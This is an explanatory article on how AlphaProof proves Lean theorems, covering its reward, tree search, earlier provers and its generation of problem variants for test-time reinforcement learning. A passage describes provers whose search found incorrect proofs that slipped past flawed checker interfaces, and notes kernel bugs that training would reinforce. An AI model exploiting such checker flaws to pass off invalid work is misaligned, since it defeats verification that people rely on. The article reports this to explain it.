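# Test-time reinforcement learning on problem variants in AlphaProof

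## Formal proof as a reinforcement learning problem

AlphaProof is a Google DeepMind program that proves mathematical statements written in Lean, a formal language whose proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the language's rules. DeepMind announced AlphaProof in *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024). The program reached that standard at the olympiad, a yearly contest for school students, together with a second system, AlphaGeometry 2, which handled the geometry.

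AlphaProof learns by reinforcement learning. A program tries actions, a rule scores the results with a number called the reward, and training adjusts the program so that it takes high-scoring actions more often. Most of this training took place before AlphaProof was given any contest problem. When search alone failed on a problem, AlphaProof generated many variants of it (special cases, generalizations, lemmas) and trained on them until it proved the original. This further training is called test-time reinforcement learning. What it rewards and what it cannot do depend on how proof writing is represented as a series of scored actions.

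### Statements, goals and tactics

Take the claim that n² + n is even for every natural number n. In Lean it looks like this:

```
theorem sq_add_self_even (n : ℕ) : Even (n ^ 2 + n) := by
  sorry
```

The first line names the theorem, introduces the variable n and, after the colon, states the claim. The word `sorry` is a placeholder for the proof. Lean accepts it with a warning, and a prover's job is to replace it with a proof that Lean accepts without one.

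In Lean, a statement is a type and a proof is a term of that type, as Kripner and Straka explain in *NanoProof* (2026), which describes an open prover built on AlphaProof's design. People can write these terms by hand, but they mostly use tactics, which Lean's textbook *Theorem Proving in Lean 4* defines as instructions for constructing the term. During a proof, Lean keeps a proof state, which is a list of open goals, each with a claim to prove and the hypotheses available for proving it. A tactic closes a goal or replaces it with new ones. The proof is complete when no goals remain.

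One tactic can leave several goals. Induction, which Lean's programming guide introduces as a tactic in its own right, leaves two here:

- the base case: 0² + 0 is even;
- the induction step: (n + 1)² + (n + 1) is even, with the hypothesis that n² + n is even.

A prover can work on these two goals separately, in either order, but some goals depend on each other. Kripner and Straka give the example of proving 2 ≤ 5 by transitivity, which leaves the goals 2 ≤ ?m and ?m ≤ 5 for some number ?m not yet chosen. Choosing ?m for one goal also changes the other, so a prover has to keep the two together until it has fixed ?m.

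### The checker's verdict

Tactics are programs, and some are long and complicated, but users don't have to trust them. *Type Checking in Lean 4* describes them as untrusted code whose only product is a term. Lean's small core, the kernel, then checks that term. This is a large part of Lean's appeal for reinforcement learning, because no human has to grade the attempts.

According to Lean's reference manual, Lean can establish that someone has proved a statement, "but not whether it is the intended statement." If a person or a program mistranslates a problem into Lean, the checker will accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. The manual also classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as possibly malicious. It recommends a stricter procedure for these, in which a separate tool compares the proved theorem with a trusted copy of the statement and can check the proof with several independently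 written kernels.

Kernels have bugs too. In July 2026 Lean's developers (2026) fixed one that let a malicious program obtain a "proof" of any statement, even under the stricter procedure. The September 2026 release of Lean fixed three more soundness issues, found by adversarial testing with AI. Such bugs are rare, and the known ones have fixes. They matter more for a prover in training than for a human user, because training will reinforce whatever the checker accepts.

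### Proof search as a decision process

A reinforcement learning problem has states, actions, a rule for moving between states, and a reward. In AlphaProof, the state is Lean's proof state, written as text. The action is a tactic, also written as text, so there is no fixed list of moves as there is in chess. Lean carries out the transition by running the tactic and returning either an error or the new goals. The reward is −1 for each tactic.

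The total reward over an attempt is the return. If every tactic led to exactly one new state, the return would simply be minus the number of tactics. When a tactic splits a goal, AlphaProof counts only the longest branch. Writing G(s) for the return from state s, and s₁, …, sₖ for the separate goals that a tactic leaves behind,

$$G(s) = -1 + \min_i G(s_i),$$

and a branch with nothing left to prove contributes 0. Kripner and Straka put the same rule another way: the reward is minus the depth of the proof tree.

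In the example, induction costs one step. The base case takes one more, since a simplification tactic disposes of 0² + 0. The induction step takes three:

1. rewrite (n + 1)² + (n + 1) as (n² + n) + 2(n + 1);
2. apply the fact that a sum of two even numbers is even, using the hypothesis for n² + n;
3. close the remaining goal, that 2(n + 1) is even, with a library lemma.

The branches are worth −1 and −3, so the return is −1 + min(−1, −3) = −4, although the proof contains five tactics. Removing a tactic would improve the return only in the longer branch, not in the base case. A different proof does better still, with a return of −2. It factors n² + n as n(n + 1) in one tactic, then cites the library's lemma that a product of consecutive numbers is even. The rule favours short proofs and, among proofs of equal length, those that split into parallel branches.

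*Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) defines the problem differently. The state is the text of the partial proof so far, and an action appends a tactic to it. Lean's feedback affects the reward but not the transition. AlphaProof's design gives the prover more information, since after every step it has Lean's list of what remains to prove.

### Policy, value and search

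The policy is the neural network that proposes tactics. Given a proof state, it assigns a probability to each possible next tactic. AlphaProof's network has 3 billion parameters and produces six candidate tactics at a time, according to the supplement to *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., *Nature*, 2025). Training raises the probability of tactics that appeared in successful proofs.

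The same network also produces a value estimate, a prediction of the return from a given state. In the example, an accurate estimate would be −4 at the start, −1 for the base case and −3 for the induction step. An estimate near zero means the proof is almost done. AlphaProof learns to make this prediction by classifying the return into one of 64 bins. The value estimate lets the system abandon a bad approach without following it to the end.

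Tree search combines the policy and the value estimate. The method comes from AlphaZero, DeepMind's earlier program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. The search grows a tree from the theorem, which is its root, by running many simulations. In each simulation, it moves down from the root, choosing the most promising tactic at each state, until it reaches a state it hasn't yet expanded. There it samples tactics from the policy, runs them in Lean and discards those that produce errors. It then uses the value estimate to update the averages stored along the path back to the root.

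"Most promising" has an exact meaning. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *REAP*, an open framework for proof search modelled on AlphaProof's, score each tactic a at state s by

$$\gamma^{-V(s,a)-1} + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)}.$$

Here V(s,a) is the estimated return, including the penalty for the tactic itself, P(s,a) is the tactic's probability under the policy, and the N's count visits to the state and to the tactic. The constant γ is just below 1 (0.99 in AlphaProof), and c, which grows slowly with the number of visits, sets how much the search explores. The first term equals 1 if the tactic would finish the proof at once and about 0.97 if the estimated return is −4. The second term is large for tactics that have a high probability under the policy and that the search has seldom tried.

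When a tactic splits a goal, the search instead prefers the subgoal that looks hardest, because all of them need proofs. In the example, it would favour the induction step over the base case. This fits the return, which depends only on the longest branch, and it avoids work on easy branches when the hard one may never be proved.

There are endless possible tactics, so six candidates may not include a good one. The search can therefore sample again at a state, but only after enough visits. In Wang and colleagues' version of the rule, the number of samplings M at a state may grow only while M ≤ C·N^α, where N is the number of visits. AlphaProof's published constants are C = 0.01 and α = 0.6. If AlphaProof uses the same version, a state gets its second batch of tactics only after roughly 2,150 visits. A small search therefore depends heavily on the first tactics the policy samples, and a better-trained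 policy can succeed where more searching with the old one would not.

### Episodes and budgets

An episode is one attempt to prove or disprove one statement. Disproving a statement means proving its negation, which was the goal of half of AlphaProof's attempts in main training. An episode begins when the matchmaker component picks the statement and sets how much search to use on it. It ends in success when every branch of some proof in the tree has closed. The return covers only that episode, so a tactic gets no credit for making a later one easier.

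In a board game, the program searches, commits to a move and searches again from the new position, so an episode contains many searches. Kripner and Straka point out that a prover never has to commit to a step. It runs a single search per attempt, and the finished proof is a subtree of the search tree.

Most episodes on hard statements fail, and a failed episode ends when it reaches the cap on simulations. The system may return to the statement later with a changed network. In main training, AlphaProof started with a cap of 250 simulations per statement and raised it after each failure, up to 16,000.

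Each episode is tightly capped, but the total compute used on a problem can be very large. Hubert and colleagues measure it in TPU-days. One TPU-day is the work that one of Google's AI chips, called TPUs, does in a day, so 500 TPU-days could mean 500 chips for a day or 50 chips for ten. In their benchmark tests, compute per problem ranges from 2 TPU-minutes for search alone to 500 TPU-days with test-time reinforcement learning, which is 360,000 times as much. The larger amount allows many episodes on many variants, and the network keeps what it has learned from one episode to the next.

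### Three meanings of "objective"

People use "objective" to mean the task that designers set, the quantity that training increases, or whatever a trained model may be pursuing. These are easy to confuse for a theorem prover, because all three seem to be "prove the theorem".

The designers want a correct proof of a target formal statement, which expresses some mathematical problem. They may also want the proof to be readable or instructive, but the reward does not depend on either quality.

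The training objective is the quantity that the weight updates increase on average. One can describe it loosely as the expected return, but the updates follow something more indirect. In REAP, which copies AlphaProof's scheme here, the system first collects proofs that its search has found and Lean has verified. It then minimizes

$$-\lambda_P\,\mathbb{E}[\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)] \;-\; \lambda_V\,\mathbb{E}[\log p_\theta(y \mid s)].$$

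The first term is small when the policy π gives high probability to the tactics a in those proofs, and the second is small when the network accurately predicts the remaining cost y. The λ's set the relative weights of the two terms. The network therefore learns to imitate the proofs its own search finds. The preference for short proofs comes from the search, which favors them, and from the labels y.

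This objective can differ slightly from the task, because the return counts tactics and a single tactic can do any amount of work. AlphaProof's proof of Problem 2 from the 2020 olympiad, an inequality in four variables, has two top-level tactics. One applies the weighted inequality between arithmetic and geometric means, and the other calls an automated solver for nonlinear inequalities. By the count above, the proof scores −2, better than the induction proof that n² + n is even. Wang and colleagues found the same tendency during training, as their prover's later proofs took fewer steps and each step contained more operations and more calls to solvers.

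The interface between a prover and Lean can also accept incorrect proofs, which defeats the purpose of formal checking. Kripner and Straka's prover found 12 such proofs on the validation half of a standard benchmark. Their interface had skipped the kernel's check on terms that individual tactics introduced, so it accepted a proof that ordinary Lean rejects for containing an unfilled placeholder. They repaired the interface and now also check every finished proof in Lean directly. Wang and colleagues likewise replay each proof from the start before counting it. A search that tries many tactics and keeps whatever passes will find any flaws in its checker that are within reach, so the incorrect proofs aren't evidence that the prover was trying to cheat.

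The reward doesn't show whether a trained model has a goal of its own. Such a goal would be something the model represents internally and uses to choose its actions, including in situations unlike those of its training. A network that has learned to map proof states to good tactics might contain such a goal, or it might contain only the mapping. Finding out would take evidence about the network's internal workings or its behaviour outside the training conditions.

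## Learning from the problems to be solved, before AlphaProof

Before AlphaProof, between 2018 and 2022, several groups built provers that learned from their own proofs or trained on the statements they were supposed to prove. All of them trained on many theorems at once.

### Training across a corpus

In *Reinforcement Learning of Theorem Proving* (2018), Kaliszyk, Urban and colleagues applied the methods of AlphaZero to 32,524 problems from the Mizar library, a large collection of formal mathematics. They worked in first-order logic, which is simpler than Lean's logic, and started from a deliberately weak prover that chose its steps at random. They added tree search, a policy and a value estimate to this prover, using sets of decision trees rather than neural networks for the policy and value.

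In each round of training, the prover attempted every training problem, with a limit of 200,000 inference steps per problem. The policy then learned to predict how often the search had chosen each step. The value function learned to predict 0 for states in a failed search and $0.99^d$ for states in a successful one, where d is the number of steps left in the proof.

The prover was trained on 29,272 of the problems and tested on 3,252 that were held back. Before any learning, it solved 804 of the test problems, while a conventional prover with a hand-designed search solved 1,143. By the fifth round it solved 1,624, 42% more than the conventional prover.

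Progress on the training problems soon leveled off. The prover solved 7,348 of them before learning and 14,155 in the third round, but no more than 14,498, just under half, in any later round. All of the problems were provable, since other automated provers had already proved them.

Systems that alternated between proving and learning appeared about ten years before this, but Kaliszyk and colleagues point out that they learned only high-level choices, such as which known facts to give an ordinary prover. Bansal, Loos and colleagues (2019) extended reinforcement learning to tactic-based provers with *HOList*, a training environment for the proof assistant HOL Light.

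### Expert iteration and the statement curriculum

Expert iteration, which comes from game-playing programs of 2017, alternates between search and imitation. A search can try thousands of tactics, so it finds proofs that the network alone would miss. Training the network on those proofs makes the next search stronger. Polu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning*, used it in Lean with a language model of 774 million parameters. One iteration goes like this:

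1. Search for a proof of each statement with the current model.
2. Keep the successful searches and throw away the failed ones.
3. Pool the new proof steps with those from earlier iterations and with human proofs from Lean's library, removing duplicates.
4. Retrain the original model on the pool.

The model proved 67.8% of about 25,000 theorems from Lean's library in the first iteration and 76.0% in the ninth. Its average proof shrank from 4.8 steps to 4.0. It improved even though it had human proofs of all these theorems from the start. Using the same compute for search alone produced a much smaller gain.

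Polu and colleagues focused mainly on where a prover can get suitable problems. A program that learns a board game by playing itself always has an opponent of its own strength, but a prover has a fixed list of statements, and nothing generates an easier one to try first when a statement is far too hard. They proposed adding statements of varied difficulty, without proofs, so that the prover could progress from easier statements to harder ones.

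"Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning" tested expert iteration on 5,600 artificial inequalities, generated by composing well-known inequalities, such as Cauchy–Schwarz, to depths from 0 to 6, with 800 statements at each depth. The model also received proofs of 100 easy inequalities to start with. Search without retraining proved none of the 800 statements at depth 6, however many iterations it ran, while expert iteration proved six. That is very few, but the model had no proofs of that depth to imitate, so it must have learned from easier statements.

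Adding practice problems improved results on real competition problems only slightly. The miniF2F benchmark contains 488 formalized competition problems, half for validation and half for testing. Polu and colleagues formalized 327 textbook exercises by hand for the prover to practice on. With 64 attempts per problem, the starting model proved 33.6% of the test half. Expert iteration on library theorems raised this to 35.2%, and adding the inequalities and exercises raised it to 36.6%, a further gain of three or four problems. The prover solved only 100 of the 327 exercises, which Polu and colleagues took as a sign that the gaps in difficulty between exercises were too large.

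### Training on the evaluation statements

Polu and colleagues kept their practice problems separate from miniF2F. In some of the experiments in *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving* (2022), Lample, Lachaux and colleagues gave the training loop the evaluation statements themselves, without proofs, and counted how many it could prove. They call this the transductive setup.

Learning from the problems to be solved isn't cheating, since the prover still has to find every proof itself. But the score then measures how many problems on a known list the system can solve when it is allowed to study that list for days. This is also what we want to know about a system facing an olympiad paper or an open conjecture. To measure general skill, the researchers also tested the system on statements it had never seen.

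Their search resembles AlphaProof's, with a different notion of value. A state's value is the estimated probability that the prover can prove it, and when a tactic leaves several subgoals these probabilities multiply:

$$v(g) = \prod_i v(g_i).$$

Two subgoals valued at 0.5 each therefore give 0.25. AlphaProof's value depends only on the longest branch, so adding a second subgoal of equal length does not change it.

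Training was online, with search and training running at the same time. Provers sent their results to the trainers and fetched updated weights every five minutes. Lample and colleagues also tried updates every hour and every six hours, and more frequent updates gave better results throughout. The policy was trained only on successful searches, using only the shortest or fastest proof from each. The value estimate was also trained on failed searches. A goal's label was 0 if every tactic sampled for it had failed, and the search's final estimate if the search had visited the goal often.

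The table compares the system before and after online training. Metamath is another formal language, with very small proof steps. Equations is a simple environment that Lample and colleagues built for proving identities and inequalities.

| Evaluation set | Statements used in training? | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metamath validation, 8 attempts | yes | 61.0% | 81.0% |
| Metamath test, 8 attempts | no | 55.8% | 65.6% |
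| miniF2F validation | yes | 38.5% (64 attempts) | 58.6% (at least once during training) |
| miniF2F test, 64 attempts | no | 35.3% | 41.0% |
| Equations, 160 textbook identities | yes | at most 36% | 91.3% (at least once during training) |

The Metamath rows are the cleanest comparison because the number of attempts is the same before and after training. Training raised the success rate by 20 percentage points on statements the system had practised on and by about 10 on statements it hadn't. The miniF2F validation figures exaggerate the gain, since a problem counts as solved if any of the many attempts during training succeeded.

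More attempts alone don't explain the improvement. In a smaller Metamath run, a model without online training levelled off at 66%, while one that kept learning passed 74% after the same number of attempts. The gap on the Equations identities was much larger, again with a similar number of attempts. There the starting model had seen only randomly generated statements, which look quite different from textbook identities. After training on the identities themselves, the system proved, for instance, that

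$$\sinh(x/2) = \frac{\sinh x}{\sqrt{2(1+\cosh x)}}$$

in 82 steps.

Some problems remained unsolved after many attempts. Lample and colleagues also trained on the 327 textbook exercises. After one day, the system had attempted each exercise about 250 times and solved 110. It solved 29 more over the next six days, leaving 188 unsolved. They concluded that the existing statements would probably not be enough in the long run, and that provers would need to generate new theorems automatically.

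The miniF2F scores are now out of date. *REAL-Prover* (2025) lists several provers above 60% on the same test set, and those figures are old too.

### Training for one theorem

In July 2024, a few days after DeepMind announced AlphaProof, Rute (2024) discussed in the Lean community chat thread *Reinforcement learning for solving a single theorem* why training on one problem might beat searching for longer. Independent attempts at a proof share nothing. Branches of one search tree share their first steps, but if one branch gets stuck on a subgoal, another can get stuck on a similar one and repeat all the work. Training carries what is learned in one attempt over to the others. Rute expected this to be worthwhile once a system spends hours or days on a problem.

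Rute added that reinforcement learning over a corpus was common, but that only one paper, *TacticZero* (Wu, Norrish and colleagues, 2021), had used it to solve a single theorem. However, the paper describes training on many theorems. Wu and colleagues took 1,342 theorems from the library of HOL4, a proof assistant that also uses tactics, trained the system on 80% of them and tested it on the rest. In each round of training, the system attempted every training theorem once. With up to eight attempts per theorem, it proved 62.3% of the unseen ones, compared with 14.2% for random choices and 64.5% for an existing tool that passes goals to conventional provers. In the conference version of the paper, TacticZero outperforms tools of this kind. An earlier version of the system, which Wu and colleagues (2020) presented in a talk, also trained on many theorems, in that case from the theory of lists.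 Each episode does concern a single theorem, which may be what Rute had in mind.

TacticZero learned something from failed attempts because it rewarded individual tactics as well as complete proofs. The reward was 0.1 for a tactic that ran and left new subgoals, 0.2 for one that closed its goal and −0.1 for any other. A complete proof added 5 or 15, depending on how hard the theorem had been so far, and a failed attempt subtracted 5. However, the system could collect rewards without getting closer to a proof. An attempt could last 50 steps, and 50 tactics that ran but led nowhere would earn 5 points, enough to cancel the penalty for failing (ignoring a small discount on later rewards). Wu and colleagues also stored successful proofs. If the system failed on a theorem it had proved before, they trained it again on one of its recent proofs, which helps when successes are rare but requires at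 least one.

Outside mathematics, people were already training models on individual test problems. Yu Sun and colleagues introduced test-time training under that name in 2019, for image recognition. Before classifying a picture, their program made rotated copies of it and trained briefly on predicting the rotation, a task that needs no human labels. By 2024 Jack Cole was using the approach with a language model on ARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples and apply it to a new grid. Rute thought the approach was a natural fit for ARC, since each puzzle is itself a small learning problem. A model can train on the solved examples in an ARC puzzle, whereas a theorem to be proved comes with none.

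### When every attempt fails

Suppose that one attempt at a statement succeeds with probability p. The chance of at least one proof in n independent attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of proving a statement, a thousand attempts have a 63% chance of producing a proof, but at 1 in 1,000,000 that falls to 0.1%. Expert iteration will then almost certainly collect no proof of the statement, and the next model will be the same as if the statement had not been on the list. The failures can still train a value estimate to recognize which states look hopeless, but this doesn't teach the policy what to try instead. Lample and colleagues describe the same problem within a single search, which has no information about where to sample next if every sampled tactic fails at a goal.

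The DeepMind paper *Proving Theorems using Incremental Learning and Hindsight Experience Replay* (Aygün, Orseau and colleagues, 2021) describes a "blind spot" of provers that learn only from successful proofs. Such a prover stops improving if there is a large gap in difficulty between the statements it can prove and the next hardest, and it never starts learning if all the statements are too hard at first.

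Their remedy was to change the goal after the fact. Their prover works forwards, deriving new formulas from the axioms and the negation of the target until it reaches a contradiction. A failed attempt still produces thousands of correctly derived formulas. One can treat any of them as the original goal and use the steps that led to it as a training example. Starting from an untrained network, the prover matched or beat E, a leading conventional prover, in 16 of 20 problem domains. It also found shorter proofs than E about 98% of the time.

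This is harder to do with Lean tactics, which mostly work backwards from the target. A failed backward search leaves unproved goals that would be enough to prove the target. *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) therefore relabels only the forward-reasoning parts of a search, because a backward step changes the goal. *Self-Supervised Theorem Discovery in a Formal Axiomatic System* (2026) uses a system in which every step is forward. A backward search can still save the subgoals it proved. When Lample and colleagues trained on all of these instead of only on proofs of the main theorem, their score on the Equations identities rose from 71.3% to 78.1%, but their score on Metamath validation fell from 68.6% to 65%.

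Relabelled goals and leftover subgoals are also limited to what the search happened to reach. Training on them teaches the prover about the general area, but they may have little to do with what makes the target hard.

Learning from complete proofs doesn't help when there is only one target problem, because the system has nothing to train on until it finds a proof, and by then the problem is solved. Expert iteration and HyperTree Proof Search avoided this difficulty because they had hundreds or thousands of statements, and learning from the easier ones prepared the model for some of the harder ones. A single olympiad problem doesn't come with easier related problems, so AlphaProof generates them as variants of the target.

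## How AlphaProof generated variants and trained on them

AlphaProof can learn from a variant only if it proves or disproves that variant. An untrained network would fail on both an olympiad problem and its variants, so DeepMind first trained AlphaProof on tens of millions of other Lean statements. Test-time reinforcement learning later applied much of the same training process to one problem.

The settings for both phases come from the supplement by Hubert and colleagues, which lists them with little commentary. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (Chen and Jiang, 2026) explains how the parts fit together, but Chen and Jiang are outsiders to the project, and some of their figures are wrong. They give the network 30 billion parameters, ten times the real number, and put test-time training at several TPU-days per problem, whereas Hubert and colleagues report budgets of 50 and 500 TPU-days. Details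 that only Chen and Jiang report therefore deserve some caution.

### Main training

AlphaProof's network first learned from about 300 billion tokens (words or fragments of words) of text by predicting the next token and filling in missing stretches. According to *AlphaProof Paper*, a reader's notes on a blog post by team member Julian Schrittwieser, this text was all mathematics and code, with no general web pages.

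DeepMind then fine-tuned the network on 300,000 state–tactic pairs from Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Each pair consists of a proof state and the tactic that a human proof used there. Fine-tuning took 500 training steps of 4,096 pairs each, or about seven passes through the data, compared with a million steps for the reinforcement learning that followed.

Reinforcement learning needs problems to attempt, but most competition problems exist only in ordinary language. DeepMind therefore used autoformalization, the machine translation of mathematics into a formal language. Axios' *Google DeepMind AI becoming a math whiz* (2024) reported that Thomas Hubert told a press briefing the team had fine-tuned Google's Gemini model to translate a million problem statements from English into Lean. This produced about 80 million formal statements, according to Chen and Jiang and to Nature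 Asia (2025).

Each original problem has an average of 80 Lean statements, because a translator can make different choices when formalizing the same problem. For example, the question "For which natural numbers n is n² + n prime?" has only one answer, n = 1, since n² + n = n(n + 1). One translation might claim that n² + n is prime exactly when n = 1. Another might claim that it is prime exactly when n = 2, which is false, and a third might let n be any integer, which adds the solution n = −2. All three are legitimate Lean statements, and each poses a slightly different problem.

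Hubert and colleagues tracked the translator's quality with an internal benchmark of 100 problems from even-numbered years. It contains 50 olympiad problems and 50 from the Putnam, a North American contest for undergraduates.

The matchmaker sent the translated statements to many copies of the prover running in parallel. Each copy tried to prove or disprove its statement, and successful attempts of either kind supplied new state–tactic pairs for training the network. The improved network could then prove or disprove harder statements. Google DeepMind ran this loop for weeks before the 2024 olympiad, and Chen and Jiang estimate that it used tens of thousands of TPU-days.

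### What the prover learns from a wrong translation

Many of the 80 million machine translations will be wrong, but, as Chen and Jiang point out, a wrong translation is still a precise statement that the prover can try to prove or disprove.

Suppose the original problem is to prove that n − 1 < n for every natural number n. A literal translation into Lean is false because Lean's subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero, so 0 − 1 equals 0 and the statement becomes 0 < 0 when n = 0. AlphaProof can disprove the translation by supplying n = 0 and computing both sides. Lean checks that disproof as strictly as any other proof, so every tactic in it is a correct step from the state where it occurs. The network learns a little about trying small cases and about Lean's subtraction, both of which it will need for other problems.

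Other mistakes produce statements that are true for trivial reasons. If a translator writes hypotheses that contradict each other, anything follows from them, so the prover only has to find the contradiction. Finding contradictions is also a useful skill, since many real proofs work that way, but practising it on thousands of similar statements would add very little.

So the translator's errors can't put false steps into the training data, but they can waste effort and fill the training set with the wrong kind of problem. A prover trained mostly on problems that depend on quirks of Lean's subtraction would get very good at those problems but stay weak at number theory.

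The target problem, however, needs an accurate translation, because otherwise AlphaProof would be trying to prove the wrong statement. So people translated the 2024 contest problems into Lean by hand, even though DeepMind had a trained translator.

### Fixing the target

Test-time reinforcement learning starts from one fixed formal statement. For a problem that begins "Prove that ...", the statement is just the problem translated into Lean. Many olympiad problems instead ask for an answer, such as all functions with a given property, and Lean can't check a proof until someone adds the answer to the statement.

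For each of these problems, DeepMind had Gemini 1.5 Pro, a publicly available model at the time, generate hundreds of candidate answers with the help of Python and some handwritten examples. The published article describes this step in a passage that a reader quotes in *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)*, a Lean chat thread started by team member Wieser (2025). Putting a candidate into the formal problem gives a complete statement. If the candidate is wrong, the statement is false, and AlphaProof may be able to disprove it quickly. Each plausible candidate that remains is a possible target.

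### Kinds of variant

Accounts of AlphaProof describe its variants mostly in general terms. The table shows what they could look like for an invented target problem, much easier than an olympiad problem: if a, b and c are positive real numbers with abc = 1, then a + b + c ≥ 3.

| Kind of variant | Example | True? |
|---|---|---|
| Special case | If also c = 1, then a + b + c ≥ 3 | yes |
| Restricted range | The same claim for numbers below 2 | yes |
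| Generalization | If n positive numbers have product 1, their sum is at least n | yes |
| Possible lemma | x + 1/x ≥ 2 for every positive x | yes |
| Analogy | Under the same hypotheses, ab + bc + ca ≥ 3 | yes |
| Changed hypothesis | The same claim with abc ≥ 1 in place of abc = 1 | yes |
| Dropped hypothesis | The same claim without requiring positive numbers | no: take −1, −1 and 1 |

According to Rute, Pushmeet Kohli, who leads DeepMind's work on AI for science, said in a podcast interview that AlphaProof would first try a statement for even numbers, rational numbers, or numbers below some bound. These variants make the same claim about fewer numbers. They are often easier to prove than the target because the prover can use the extra information about the numbers.

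Chen and Jiang list simplified, analogous and generalized versions of the target problem, along with small changes to its assumptions. Boulay, Moulin and Chai add related lemmas in slides for a university course. Chen and Jiang's example of a simplification is removing a condition, which makes a statement easier if the condition is part of the conclusion, but stronger and possibly false if it is a hypothesis, as in the last row of the table. Their example of an analogy, replacing an algebraic structure with a topological one, changes the problem much more than any variant in the table does.

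Generalizations can be useful practice because some are easier to prove than the target, even though they claim more. Suppose the target is that the sum of the first n odd numbers is always a perfect square. A direct proof by induction fails because knowing that the previous sum was some square doesn't help with the next one. Induction does prove the stronger claim that the sum equals n², because adding the next odd number, 2n + 1, gives (n + 1)². A prover that has practised on the stronger claim has a good chance of finding it again as a step towards the weaker one.

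A false variant can help in a similar way. The counterexample −1, −1, 1 shows that any proof of the inequality must use the numbers' positivity. A mathematician would note this and look for the place where it matters. AlphaProof keeps only the tactics of the disproof, so it practices handling such expressions but has no explicit record that the proof must use positivity.

### Who writes the variants, and how many

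According to Chen and Jiang, a large language model writes most of the variants, and a program makes the small changes to assumptions. DeepMind's 2024 post describes the variants only as "self-generated". Neither Chen and Jiang, the post, nor the supplement specifies whether the language model wrote them directly in Lean or in English for the translator to convert.

DeepMind seems more likely to have generated the variants directly in Lean than to have reworded the English problem and translated the results, but it could have used both methods. The target already existed in Lean by this point, and a program that alters hypotheses needs a formal text to work on. Editing that text would also avoid a second round of translation errors. However, the notes in *AlphaProof Paper* describe a language model rewording the question thousands of times, which sounds more like rewriting the English.

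The evidence on whether the generator learned is also indirect. DeepMind's post describes a loop that trains the prover by reinforcing proofs of the variants. Hubert and colleagues' supplement lists settings for the prover's training and for the matchmaker, but none for training a generator. Most likely the generator stayed fixed during a run. If so, it never learned which variants had helped, and the matchmaker had to sort useful variants from useless ones.

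The reported number of variants differs by a factor of a thousand. Hubert and colleagues report "millions" in their abstract, Boulay and colleagues give hundreds of thousands, and *AlphaProof Paper* gives thousands of rewordings. Hubert and colleagues' figure is the most authoritative because they developed AlphaProof. But their abstract doesn't specify whether the millions are for one problem or for all problems combined, and the smaller figures may count something else. For example, a few thousand requests to a language model could produce a much larger set if each returned several statements and a program then altered them all.

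### The training loop

Once the target and its variants are ready, a run goes like this:

1. Load the network that main training produced.
2. Let the matchmaker pick a statement, either the target or a variant, and set a budget of simulations.
3. Search for a proof or disproof within that budget.
4. If the search succeeds and Lean accepts the result, store its state–tactic pairs.
5. Update the network on a mixture of the new pairs and older ones.
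6. Go back to step 2 with the updated network.
7. Stop when Lean accepts a proof of the target, or when the compute runs out.

The steps overlap in practice. Many copies of the prover search at the same time while training goes on.

Chen and Jiang describe the target problem as part of the curriculum from the start, so the system doesn't wait until it has finished training on the variants to attempt it. If an early update is enough for the system to solve the target, an attempt soon after can end the run.

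Updating the network can do more than repeating the search. Suppose the target's proof depends on an unusual first tactic, which the network proposes with a probability of 1 in 100,000. AlphaProof samples six tactics at a time, so if each attempt draws one batch at the first state, the tactic has a 0.3% chance of appearing at least once in 50 attempts. If the same tactic proves many of the variants, and training on them raises its probability to 1 in 100, the chance over 50 attempts becomes 95%. This works even if the variants don't closely resemble the target, as long as some of them can be proved with the same tactic and are easy enough for the prover to find it.

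The invented inequality shows what such a tactic might be. Lean's solver for nonlinear inequalities often needs hints, which are facts it can multiply and add together. Typical hints are that (a − b)² and (b − c)² aren't negative. AlphaProof's proof of Problem 2 from the 2020 olympiad ends by calling this solver with five hints beyond the facts already in the proof state. Finding the right set of hints for the full problem could take a very long time, but a special case with two variables may need only one hint. Proving a few hundred related inequalities gives the network examples of hints that tend to work.

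AlphaProof applies what it learns from a variant to the target only through the network's weights. Neither DeepMind nor Chen and Jiang describe it adding proved variants to the library, where a later proof could cite them. So even if AlphaProof has already proved a generalization that would settle the target in one line, it has to prove that generalization again within the target's proof, though it has become much more likely to find the steps.

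The weights trained for one target problem seem to have been used only for that problem. Chen and Jiang describe each run as starting from the general model. The supplement supports this, since the older examples mixed into test-time training come from Mathlib and the main-training model, with none from runs on other problems. AlphaProof would therefore not have carried what it learned on one contest problem over to the next. Neither source mentions what happened to the specialized networks after their runs ended.

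### Settings for the two phases

Hubert and colleagues give these values. A dash means that they print nothing for test-time training.

| Setting | Main training | Test-time training |
|---|---|---|
| Share of each batch from older examples | 10% | 25% |
| Source of older examples | 300,000 Mathlib pairs | the same pairs, plus samples from the main-training model |
| Store of recent pairs | 60 million | 20 million |
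| Pairs per training step | 4,096 | – |
| Weight on predicting tactics | 1.0 | – |
| Weight on predicting the return | 0.001 | – |
| Training steps | 1 million | 2.5 million |
| Share of attempts that try to disprove | 50% | – |
| "Trust count" | 8 | 5 |
| "Trust count" for proved statements | 12 | – |
| Selection weight: interesting | 1.0 | – |
| Selection weight: undecided | 0.1 | – |
| Selection weight: fully proved | 0.001 | – |
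| Selection weight: disproved | 0 | – |
| Simulations at first attempt | 250 | 125 |
| Growth in simulations after each failure | × 1.17 | × 2 |
| Maximum simulations | 16,000 | – |

The dashes probably mean "unchanged". Elsewhere in the supplement, Hubert and colleagues print a dash for the size of the network's input during fine-tuning on Mathlib. That size can't have been zero, so the dash must stand for the value in the previous column. The same goes for the number of pairs per training step. The meaning of the dash is less certain for the disproof rate, because when a contest asks for a proof of a given claim, the claim is almost certainly true, and using half the attempts to disprove it would be wasteful. The calculations below treat every dash as "unchanged", though Hubert and colleagues don't confirm this reading in the table.

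On that reading, each test-time training step used 1,024 older pairs and 3,072 new ones, compared with about 410 and 3,686 in main training. The larger share of older pairs at test time presumably protects general skills. A network trained for days only on variants of one inequality might lose the ability to do the routine algebra that the final proof also needs.

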